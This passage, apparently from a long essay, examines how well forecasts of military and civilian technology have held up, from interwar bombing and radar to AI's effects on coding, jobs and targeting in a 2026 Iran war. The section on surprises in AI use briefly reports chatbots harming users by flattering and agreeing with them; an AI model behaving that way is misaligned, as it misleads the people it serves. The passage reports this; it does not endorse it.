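His political forecasts were less accurate. He expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air, but bombing alone broke neither Britain nor Germany. He also doubted that any promise not to use a weapon would hold once a country was desperate, and gave poison gas as an example. Nobody dropped gas on European cities in the Second World War, largely because the other side could have done the same.

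### What secrecy hid

Baldwin told the Commons that Britain was also preparing for air attack, but more quietly than its neighbours and so far "without any publicity". He meant civil precautions, since British radar did not yet exist. The government kept radar secret once it did exist, so members of the public who still repeated Baldwin's argument in 1938 could not have known it was out of date.

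Secrecy was much less effective against foreign scientists. Several countries developed radar independently in the mid-1930s, and Germany had working sets when the war began. But by 1940 Britain had also built an organisation that passed radar reports to its fighter squadrons. This suggests that an invention is harder to keep secret than the way a country uses it, because physicists everywhere can work out what is possible, but not how a foreign air force has arranged its control rooms.

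Some weapons work only while they remain secret. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) quotes an assessment that radio intelligence was the single most important factor in defeating German submarines in the First World War. The British had broken German codes and could follow German messages at sea. Neither a German admiral nor a forecaster who accurately counted submarines and destroyers in 1914 would have taken this into account.

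Secrecy also leaves room for rumours. In the 1930s a false rumour that Germany had a death ray led the British Air Ministry to consult Robert Watson-Watt, a Scottish physicist. He thought such a weapon unlikely and suggested using radio to detect aircraft instead. This suggestion helped to produce radar, which made Baldwin's forecast obsolete.

### A forecast that governments ignored

Baldwin thought fear of bombing might deter people from war but was much more likely to make them want more arms. Britain did respond by building bombers as a deterrent. In 1934 it also set up a scientific committee to look for a defence, partly because people believed nothing could stop the bomber. The committee went on to promote radar.

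Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway financier, had the opposite experience. In *The Future of War*, a six-volume study published in 1898, he argued that smokeless powder, magazine rifles and better artillery had made attacks across open ground ruinous. Soldiers would dig in, and neither side could win quickly. The war would go on until the strain on food supplies and public finances brought hunger, bankruptcy and revolution. He concluded that war between great powers had become impossible, in the sense that no government could fight one without destroying itself.

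As a description of the western front, this is one of the best effect forecasts anyone has made. It was also partly right about politics, since the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires all fell during the war or soon after. But Bloch hoped governments would avoid such a war once they understood it, and in 1914 they went to war anyway, many expecting to win quickly. A ruinous war is still possible because the people who start it may not believe the forecast, or may fear that not fighting would be worse.

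Bloch also underestimated how long industrial states could keep fighting. He was more successful at studying the new rifles' effect on soldiers than at studying what factories could supply to armies. Ding and Dafoe note that Britain had 154 aeroplanes in August 1914 and was making 30,000 a year by the end of the war.

Richard Gatling, who invented an early machine gun, had similar hopes. In 1891 he imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch, and thought it would bring peace. Horowitz points out that the real machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it. When both sides had it, together with barbed wire, it helped produce a stalemate. Its political effects varied even more.

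### A forecast that the US Army believed

From 1995 the US Army ran a project called Army After Next to work out what land warfare would look like in about 2025. (Its findings were among the five sources that Kott and Perconti graded.) Its leaders worried about the Gulf War of 1991, when critics had accused the Army of responding too slowly because its heavy forces took too long to arrive and the light forces were too weak. The project proposed making vehicles much lighter and using aircraft and sensors for much of what heavy ground equipment had done.

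The result was Future Combat Systems, the largest purchasing programme the Army had ever planned. According to RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), the Army wanted to develop an entire brigade's equipment from scratch and connect it with a wireless network. The crewed vehicles were to weigh under 20 tons so that a C-130 transport aircraft could carry them. A vehicle that light can't have much armour, so it was supposed to survive because its crew would know where the enemy was and shoot first.

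The Army had tested this idea in wargames, and the games made it overconfident. RAND found that the games were originally meant to expose problems, but that the Army came to treat them as evidence for the concept. The programme assumed that Army units would have a very good picture of the battlefield. A game that makes the same assumption can show how useful such a picture would be, but not whether anyone can provide it. The two most important capabilities, transport by C-130 and immediate intelligence about the enemy, turned out to have the weakest technical support.

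By then the forecast was difficult to correct because officials had promised Congress and the public a great deal, including deployment anywhere within 96 hours. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan then showed that no intelligence available at the time could replace physical protection. The Army restructured the programme in 2004 and 2007. Robinson (2009), in *DOD memo sets tone for Army’s future after FCS*, reported that the Defense Department formally cancelled it in a memorandum of 23 June 2009.

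Robert Scales, the general who led Army After Next, still thinks its concepts were right. In *Forecasting the Future of Warfare*, Scales (2018) blames "early lock", or turning ideas into equipment before the technology is ready. He puts the loss at $18 billion and says most of the necessary technologies matured about twelve years later.

Bad timing explains why the network did not work, but the project team also misjudged whom the Army would fight. Scales admits that his team completely missed the world after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When it chose an enemy for its first game, it ruled out whole regions where it saw no vital American interests, including South Asia, which on many definitions includes Afghanistan. But the programme never faced a regular army, the opponent the Army had designed it for, so nobody knows how it would have done. RAND judged that the Army's intent was largely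 correct.

The Stryker, which did prove useful in Iraq, began as a stopgap. After an embarrassingly slow deployment to Albania in 1999, the Army put an existing eight-wheeled vehicle into light infantry brigades. Scales calls this almost accidental. For most of a decade, the Army had based much of its spending on its forecast, but the technology still did not arrive on time.

### What electricity did to war

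Carriers, bombers and the planned brigade all had a fairly definite purpose. Ding and Dafoe argue that forecasting is harder still for a general-purpose technology, using the example of electricity, which had no single military purpose. They say the military effects of such a technology are broad, because they come from many small improvements across an armed force, and delayed, because each improvement needs other inventions, trained people and changes in organisation. They add that many of the effects are indirect, since the technology makes civilian industry more productive and armies depend on that industry for weapons.

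Forecasts from the time support the claim about breadth. Many people expected electricity to produce a weapon that would win wars by itself. An 1889 publication described future engines that would give electric shocks on the battlefield, and a 1911 magazine predicted that guns would be as outdated as the bow and arrow by 1950. Armed forces instead got searchlights, telegraphs, radio, and a way to aim and fire all of a battleship's big guns together. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices and campaigned to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". The Russian navy jammed Japanese radio in battle at about the same time.

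The delay varied widely between uses. Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900. Aircraft got radios only towards the end of the First World War, and those worked badly. Germany did not equip its whole air force with radios until 1938. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers did not want people on shore giving them orders.

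To test the importance of industry, Ding and Dafoe compare Russia with Britain. The Russian military paid for research, trained scientists and bought a lot of electrical equipment. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported essential parts. In 1914 one of the two main Russian armies at the battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Germans read Russian marching orders because the Russians could not encrypt them properly, and took 100,000 prisoners. Russia's submarines, by contrast, were much closer to Britain's standard. If poverty or conservative officers had been the whole problem, the submarines should have been just as far behind.

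The comparison is clever, but it doesn't isolate a single cause. Russian submarines also suffered when the war cut off engines from Germany, and many other things went wrong at Tannenberg. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one case can't establish a general law.

The claim about delay also has a difficulty. Ding and Dafoe count a transformation as complete only once the technology has spread across a wide range of military uses, so any transformation will look slow by their definition. Their claim is therefore compatible with some uses of AI having large effects early, as wireless did at sea.

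For AI, they count from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and suggest that the slow period could last until around the 2050s. This date depends heavily on which part of the history of electrification is used as a guide. Electricity took about forty years to transform American factories, which fits a date in the 2050s. But by their own account, military electrification was not complete until the Second World War, some seventy years after the electric dynamo of 1871. Counting seventy years from the early 2010s would move the date to the early 2080s.

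### Whether AI will spread faster

One objection is that AI is software, which an army can copy at almost no cost, whereas electric motors had to be physically installed. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone flown remotely by a pilot. A version that flew itself would look the same from the outside, because only the software would differ. Training an advanced system takes a lot of computing power, but running it takes much less.

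AI might also help with its own adoption. An AI system can write the code that connects it to older equipment, translate manuals and teach soldiers how to use it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. If a shortage of skilled people slows adoption, AI should spread faster than electricity did because it supplies some of the skill. Ding and Dafoe themselves mention some evidence that the wait for a general-purpose technology to raise productivity has shortened over time.

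Copying and coding shorten the technical work, but they help less when the delay has other causes. The US Navy took fifteen years to adopt radio because its captains were protecting their authority, not because it lacked radio sets, and better software does not remove that motive. Commanders also have to decide whether to trust a system, and armed forces have to change whom they train and promote. Fighting can speed all of this up. The Navy needed the First World War, acts of Congress and presidential orders to finish its change to radio, and AI guidance for Ukrainian drones went from rare to common within about two years of war.

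So 2050 looks late for particular uses of AI, especially in countries at war, but more believable for the reorganisation of a large peacetime military. Ding and Dafoe also give a good reason to doubt that easy copying will make all armed forces equal. An army that downloads a model still needs many ordinary engineers to adapt it to hundreds of different jobs, just as an army needs more than one dynamo to electrify. They expect a wide supply of such engineers to matter more than a few star researchers.

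### What forecasters can still say

Michael Howard, a British military historian whom Scales cites, thought the purpose of studying future war was to avoid getting it terribly wrong. Forecasters can often meet this standard, which is lower than accuracy.

Forecasters can be right about the direction of change without knowing the details. Someone who said in 1890 that electricity would matter more for communication than for killing would have been correct for the next fifty years. Ding and Dafoe similarly predict that AI's combined effects on intelligence, logistics, communications and decision-making will be greater than its effects on weapons. Their prediction doesn't identify which army will benefit or when, but it gives a government a reason not to spend everything on autonomous weapons.

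Constraints are often a more reliable guide to the future than trends. In the first Army After Next game, the players assumed that they could send ground units straight from the United States into battle. A scientist from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, stopped the game and pointed out that physics and the need for fuel made this impossible. The players then had to add bases along the way. These were within range of enemy weapons, so the players also needed air defences and more transport to carry them. The scientist's objection improved the forecast more than another round of play would have. A shortage of engineers, or a powerful group of officers with a reason to resist, is a softer constraint, but people can often see it years in advance.

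Forecasters can also attach conditions to their claims. Baldwin's forecast would have held up much better if he had said that the bomber would get through as long as defenders could not find it early. The government would then have known what to watch for. When Watson-Watt showed in February 1935 that radio waves could detect an aircraft in flight, anyone who had made the conditional forecast would have known at once that it needed revising.

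## What AI is changing in civilian life, and how well that was forecast

Armed forces hide how they use AI, but many programmers work in public and app stores count downloads. Civilian life is so far the better place to check whether AI spreads slowly, as electricity did, or much faster. The results are mixed, since AI has multiplied the amount of code some programmers write but has barely changed how much new software people use.

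Forecasters who expected slow change and forecasters who expect rapid change can both accept those results. They disagree less about what AI has done so far than about which jobs will still need a person in ten years.

### The case for slow change

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, making products, and changing habits and organisations to use those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden improvement in methods need not produce a sudden change in the economy. They expect the large economic effects to take decades.

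One limit is safety. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that helps institutions make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are harder to check. For example, a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

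Another limit is that learning in the real world takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because crashes do so much damage. Offices have a milder version of the problem, because much of what their staff know is unwritten.

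This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust test scores. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. The exam mostly tests recall, which language models are good at. It measures little of the skill needed to prepare a case, which has no single right answer to grade.

The essay excludes military AI because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures, so applying its timescale to armies goes beyond its claims. An army that is losing may prefer an unreliable drone to none, whereas a hospital can wait for a better sepsis tool.

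### Factories and the J-curve

Supporters of the slow view rely heavily on the example of factory electrification. A nineteenth-century factory had one big steam engine or water wheel, which turned long shafts connected to the machines by belts. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how electric motors on individual machines replaced this system between 1880 and 1930. The change saved energy, but Devine thinks it mattered more that factories got greater output from the same capital and labour.

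At first, factory owners used electricity as a direct substitute for the central engine and found that it made little difference. They gained much more once they rearranged the whole factory around the production line, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

According to the economic historian Paul David (1990), electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in factories around 1900, and it took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. American manufacturing productivity accelerated markedly after the First World War, and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links the acceleration to the new kind of factory. An economist who judged electricity by its results in 1900, some twenty years after Edison opened his first power stations, would have badly underestimated its effects.

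A new technology can even make productivity look worse for a while. Economists usually measure productivity growth as whatever part of the growth in output they can't explain by growth in capital and labour:

*g*<sub>A</sub> = *g*<sub>Y</sub> − *s*<sub>K</sub>*g*<sub>K</sub> − *s*<sub>N</sub>*g*<sub>N</sub>

Here *g*<sub>Y</sub>, *g*<sub>K</sub> and *g*<sub>N</sub> are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, *s*<sub>K</sub> and *s*<sub>N</sub> are capital's and labour's shares of output, and *g*<sub>A</sub> is the remainder. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this formula misses investments that nobody records, such as retraining staff and redesigning how a firm works.

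Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a day, and moves ten of the workers to redesigning its operations around AI. Output falls to 90 with the same labour, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are building something valuable. When the redesign is finished, they return to their old jobs and the firm makes 115 units a day. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, which overstates the improvement, because part of the increase is the return on an investment that was left out of the statistics. On a graph, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises in the shape of a J.

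The error can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level after adjusting for hidden investments in computer hardware and software.

Flat productivity is weak evidence for the J-curve, because productivity would look flat either if firms were making valuable investments that go unmeasured or if AI weren't worth much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to tell these cases apart using share prices. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the firm presumably has unrecorded ones. This works only when investors are right. In a bubble, the method would count their excess optimism as hidden capital, which is an obvious worry with AI.

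### The case for rapid change

Supporters of the rival view expect AI to speed up research. Rendall and colleagues quote the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if companies keep scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down.

Their argument begins with the intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research. That research would cover algorithms, chips and chip factories. Because software can be copied, the number of AI systems doing research could grow far faster than the number of human researchers. Success would also attract money for more computing power. If all this holds, the same systems can then work on other sciences.

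Many AI researchers take this view seriously. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Their estimates gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Their knowledge of the technology doesn't make them good at forecasting economies.

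Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the benefits and risks of AI come mostly from using it, so even very fast progress in methods would not transform the economy by itself. A lot of knowledge also comes from experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy, and societies won't let anyone run those a thousand times faster. They also don't assume that more research means more progress. The number of machine-learning papers has been doubling in less than two years, while one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of a decade. They cite an analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields with more papers.

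AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims about slow spread and strict speed limits. Some of the disagreement comes from assuming different kinds of AI. If AI is a tool that helps existing staff, its effects are delayed until their organisation changes. But if AI could do everything the staff do, an entrepreneur could start a new company around it instead of reorganising an old one. The case for slow spread is much stronger for the first kind of AI, although a company using the second kind would still have to wait for the results of a five-year drug trial.

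### From lines of code to finished software

Programming is a good test because AI reached it early and software passes through stages that outsiders can count. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study combined public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tool.

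Demirer and colleagues studied three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. To estimate each tool's effect, they matched every developer who adopted it with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI today probably use it privately.

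The effect of using all three generations together shrinks at almost every stage of the work:

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adopting all the tools (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

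These developers wrote about seventeen times as much code and released 30% more software. Both figures are accurate, but they give very different impressions of how much more the developers produced.

The study isn't an experiment, so some developers may have adopted a tool just as they were about to get busy. Demirer and colleagues checked for this in several ways. For instance, they found that adopters and their matches were on similar paths before adoption, and they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a placebo test. Other studies have found effects of different sizes. An earlier randomised trial, which Demirer and colleagues cite, found that agents from early 2025 made experienced developers 19% less productive, though that result now mostly applies to old tools.

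Daniotti and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated a much smaller gain than 180%. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions in over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It attributed about 29% of the functions in the United States to AI, and they estimated that this had raised quarterly output by 3.6%. That figure averages the gains over all programmers, including those who hardly use AI, while Demirer and colleagues measured the effect on people who took up the tools.

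App store ratings and downloads indicate how much demand there is for the extra software. Developers released roughly 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 until early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the apps released in 2025 received about as many ratings in total in their first three months as those released in 2024. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly flat. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

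Demirer and colleagues conclude from this that people are not even getting apps that suit them better, which seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share that found an audience fell from 21% to 14%, the number that found one would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some of these might be very useful to a few people. The data also cover barely a year in which coding agents were widely used, and leave out software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit.

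### Why the gains shrink

Someone still has to review the code, fit it into the rest of the program, and decide that it is fit to release. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a standard economic model in which two inputs combine to make an output. Let *x* be the code that AI helps to produce and *h* the human effort at the next stage. If the two matter equally, output is:

*Y* = [½*x*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + ½*h*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

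The number σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25, which is low. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then −3, and the formula becomes:

*Y* = [½*x*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*h*<sup>−3</sup>]<sup>−1/3</sup>

Start with *x* and *h* both equal to 1, so that output is also 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. Making the code unlimited raises it only to 1.26, because human effort hasn't changed. Doubling both the code and the human effort raises output to 2. (The equal weights are only for illustration, and the full model has several stages, with AI helping at some of the later ones too.)

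This is the best explanation available of how one technology can have both huge and tiny effects. As long as people do the reviewing, the gain stays modest however good AI gets at writing. If AI takes over the reviewing too, the next human task becomes the limit, or there is no limit if no human task remains. The slow and rapid views therefore disagree about how many of these tasks AI will take over. The rapid view depends on AI taking over nearly all of them, including those in AI research.

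The trend in the software data gives the rapid view some support. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10%, and all three generations together raised them by 30%, so the effect on finished software has tripled in a few years. But the effect started small, and a 30% increase in releases is far short of a century of progress in a decade.

Companies' own demonstrations are harder to use as evidence. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues criticized the claim in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. The "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. It also hadn't checked whether the agents had copied an existing system. Even so, the critics, who expect slow change, accepted that the demonstration added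 to growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

### Working hours and jobs

Figures for how many people use AI can also mislead. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The same study put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour with AI was about 25% more productive than an hour without it. AI was useful, but people used it too little for it to affect the economy much. Use has presumably grown in the two years since, but the share of people who use AI still doesn't measure how much they rely on it.

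The American job market in the spring of 2026 was largely consistent with the slow view. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose assessment Kapoor and Narayanan summarise, growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

But national averages can hide large job losses in small groups. Suppose 1% of all workers are newcomers to occupations that AI does well, and a fifth of them lose their jobs. Unemployment would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to miss even though the losses would be disastrous for those workers. Comparing young workers in these occupations with young workers elsewhere is more likely to reveal such a loss, but researchers then have to rule out other causes, such as a slump in the technology industry. Studying all recent graduates avoids the need to choose which jobs count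 as exposed to AI, but it mixes the people AI affects with many it doesn't.

Daniotti and colleagues found that experienced programmers got nearly all the productivity gains from AI, with no significant benefit for those early in their careers. If employers see the same pattern, they may prefer one senior programmer with AI to several juniors, which is some reason to look for effects on jobs among newcomers first. This is only a guess, because the study measured output rather than hiring.

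None of this is strong evidence against the rapid view, because its supporters expect the dramatic effects to begin once AI can do most research, which has not happened yet. The job market of 2026 gives someone who held either view in 2024 little reason to change their mind. A better test would be whether releases of finished software start to catch up with the amount of code, since that would suggest that the human bottlenecks are easing.

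### Surprises in how people use AI

Forecasters did worse on social effects than on the economy. Most observers did not expect so many people to adopt chatbots as companions, or foresee the harm chatbots can do by flattering and agreeing with their users. Many predicted that AI would soon be manipulating elections, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* lists this among the widely predicted dangers that had not materialised. It argues that studying a technology alone won't reveal such effects, because they come from how people interact with it.

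Forecasts can also lose most of their meaning when they are made precise enough to grade. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. To make the question gradable, the website defined parity as performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a forecast about exams is little help in predicting whether AI will replace professional workers.

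Narayanan and Kapoor made two fairly definite predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think chance plays such a large part in these events that good human forecasters are already near the limit of accuracy. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI write in *AI and International Security* (2026) that by early 2026 AI could forecast world events about as accurately as experts. The prediction still stands, but AI could not improve much more without disproving it.

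Their second prediction is that AI will not be much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They discount experiments in which an AI persuades someone to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. That objection is fair, but it makes the prediction very hard to test, because no ethics committee would approve an experiment that talks people into serious harm. The prediction is also less reassuring about politics than it might seem. Voters give up almost nothing by changing their vote, so AI could become very good at persuading them to do so without proving the prediction wrong.

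### How civilian change reaches armed forces

Civilian AI adds to military power most slowly through economic growth. If two equal economies grow at 2% and 3% a year, the faster-growing one will be 22% larger after twenty years and can fund a 22% larger military budget with the same share of its income. Pruet and colleagues argue, much as Ding and Dafoe do, that long-run shifts in economic strength and general-purpose inventions have often mattered more to the balance of power than particular weapons. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. Its makers intended it for trade, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

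If the rapid view is right, this route becomes much faster. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes submarine-detection research ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and the United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned missile submarines. On the slow view, a navy would have time to notice and adapt, but governments have to order the submarines before they know which view is correct.

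Armed forces also buy AI directly from civilian companies. This saves them the cost of developing it, but they still have to put it to use. Several security experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues thought adoption would determine how much AI changes armed forces. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

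Relying on a commercial supplier also gives a military less control than owning a weapon. The Pentagon faced this problem in 2026, when it fell out with the AI company Anthropic, ordered contractors to remove the company's products, and later changed course. Removing a model can be harder than cancelling an order for trucks, because the model may be running inside software that other companies have built for the military. Removal also interrupts more work when the model has become more useful.

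Computing power might become a strategic resource. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI processors, but they leave open whether national power will come to depend on such numbers. OpenAI, whose staff have raised this possibility, would benefit if governments decided that it does. If national power does come to depend on processors, data centres will be tempting targets. An attack on one could interrupt both civilian business and military planning, as an attack on a power station can.

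Attackers may also benefit from AI sooner than everyone else. A hospital has to retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and connect AI to its old computers before it gains much, but someone breaking into its network doesn't have to do any of this. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their argument about slow diffusion does not cover misuse. They favour making society more resilient over keeping dangerous models out of circulation, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and rivals can match the leading systems within months. But resilience requires hospitals, power companies and local governments to change how they work, which Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say organisations do slowly.

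## How AI alters finding, deciding and deceiving in war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. They used the Maven Smart System, a platform that grew out of Project Maven, to help find and choose targets. In November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. The war is probably the best-documented use of AI in targeting so far, but much of the documentation comes from the people who ran the war.

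### One strike from sensor to weapon

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* defines the *kill chain* as the sequence of detecting a target, identifying it, deciding what to do about it, attacking it and assessing the outcome.

AI probably saves the most labour in detection. Project Maven began because analysts were searching drone footage frame by frame for objects that might appear for only a moment. The system now scans satellite images and other feeds for possible targets (Newsmax, *AI at War*, 2026) and draws on more than 150 data sources (Manson, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, 2026).

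The next step is to identify the object. Software can label a shape as a truck and check whether another sensor picked up a radio signal from the same spot. A spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, told Manson that AI did the initial screening and freed people for analysis and verification. By his account, then, a person would check whether the truck is a missile launcher.

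Maven sets out which aircraft and missiles a commander has available for a strike and what each could do. Its users can question it in ordinary language through Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* summarises American press reports that Claude also recommended targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Officials describe all of this as help for human experts, who remain responsible for deciding on strikes.

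The attack itself may involve no AI. Tomahawk cruise missiles have been able to steer themselves to targets since the 1980s. AI guidance matters more for Ukraine's drones, but some of it is very simple. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a drone he saw tested in Ukraine in 2024, developed by "essentially a guy in his garage". It kept some pixels in the centre of its picture as it flew, without using sophisticated machine learning.

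Finally, someone has to assess what the strike did. Software can compare pictures taken before and after, but commanders have to want to know the result. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards. Armed forces that skip this step can't tell whether AI is making their strikes more accurate.

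### What officials claim and what others have found

Most official claims are about speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said processes that used to take hours or days now take seconds. According to Army Technology, the British Army says AI cut one large battlefield analysis from 72 hours to 60 minutes. The chief executive of Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, said that cutting a kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. He has a product to sell, and Iran's continued attacks suggest he was exaggerating.

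A more specific claim is that 20 people can now do targeting work that took 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Press accounts of the Iran war repeated the claim, but Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* traces it to an American exercise called Scarlet Dragon. An exercise can show how much labour the software saves, but it is a much less reliable guide to how many of the targets would have been correct.

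Suppose the claim is correct, so that each member of the targeting staff became a hundred times as productive. Cooper described the opening attack on Iran as nearly double the scale of the one on Iraq. A hundredfold gain in one task therefore went with roughly a twofold gain in strikes, much as programmers with AI wrote seventeen times as much code and released 30% more software. An air force still needs aircraft, bombs and crews. (The comparison is rough, because the United States chose how hard to strike and had probably kept many Iranian targets on file for years.)

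Outsiders can count strikes to some extent. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. But the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven performed, so outsiders can't tell how much slower the campaign would have been without it.

Accuracy is harder still to judge. On the first day a missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children, while other reports gave more than 165. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November. Money.bg reports second-hand that, according to people familiar with the inquiry's preliminary findings, an American Tomahawk probably hit the school because the coordinates were out of date. Public satellite images showed that the school had been separate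 from the military site next door since about 2017 and had bright murals on its walls.

These reports don't establish that AI caused the mistake. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because targeting databases still had the embassy at its old address. AI may still have made the Minab strike more likely, because staff who handle a thousand targets in a day have little time to examine each one. But AI might also have prevented the strike, since software that scans satellite images for launchers could scan them for playgrounds. Lewis says that armed forces don't get such features because they rarely ask for them.

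Evidence from earlier wars is also discouraging, though secrecy limits it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, traces the use of Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia back to December 2017. During the American raid on the leader of Islamic State in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim.

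Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. But the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, and it keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the software may have had little to do with the increase. Still, the evidence undermines the hope that better detection automatically protects civilians.

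Faster targeting did not bring victory either. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets in Iran. The software could suggest what to hit next, but it could not predict whether the strikes would make Iran give in. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

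### Whether AI will make the battlefield transparent

Many people expect AI to make hiding very difficult. Sensors collect far more data than analysts can examine, so a column of tanks may go unnoticed in the footage, but software can examine all of it. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre expects AI to make the battlefield faster, more transparent and more lethal.

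Persistence also helps the side that is searching. If each pass of a satellite or drone has an independent 5% chance of spotting a hidden launcher, the launcher has a 95% chance of escaping one pass but only a 29% chance of escaping 24. But if the launcher is in a tunnel, every pass misses it for the same reason, so more passes don't help.

People made the same forecast long before AI. *The Illusion of Transparency* notes that Giulio Douhet, an Italian theorist of air power, predicted over a century ago that aircraft would end hiding on the battlefield. Aircraft did make it dangerous to move in the open by day, so armies moved at night and under cover.

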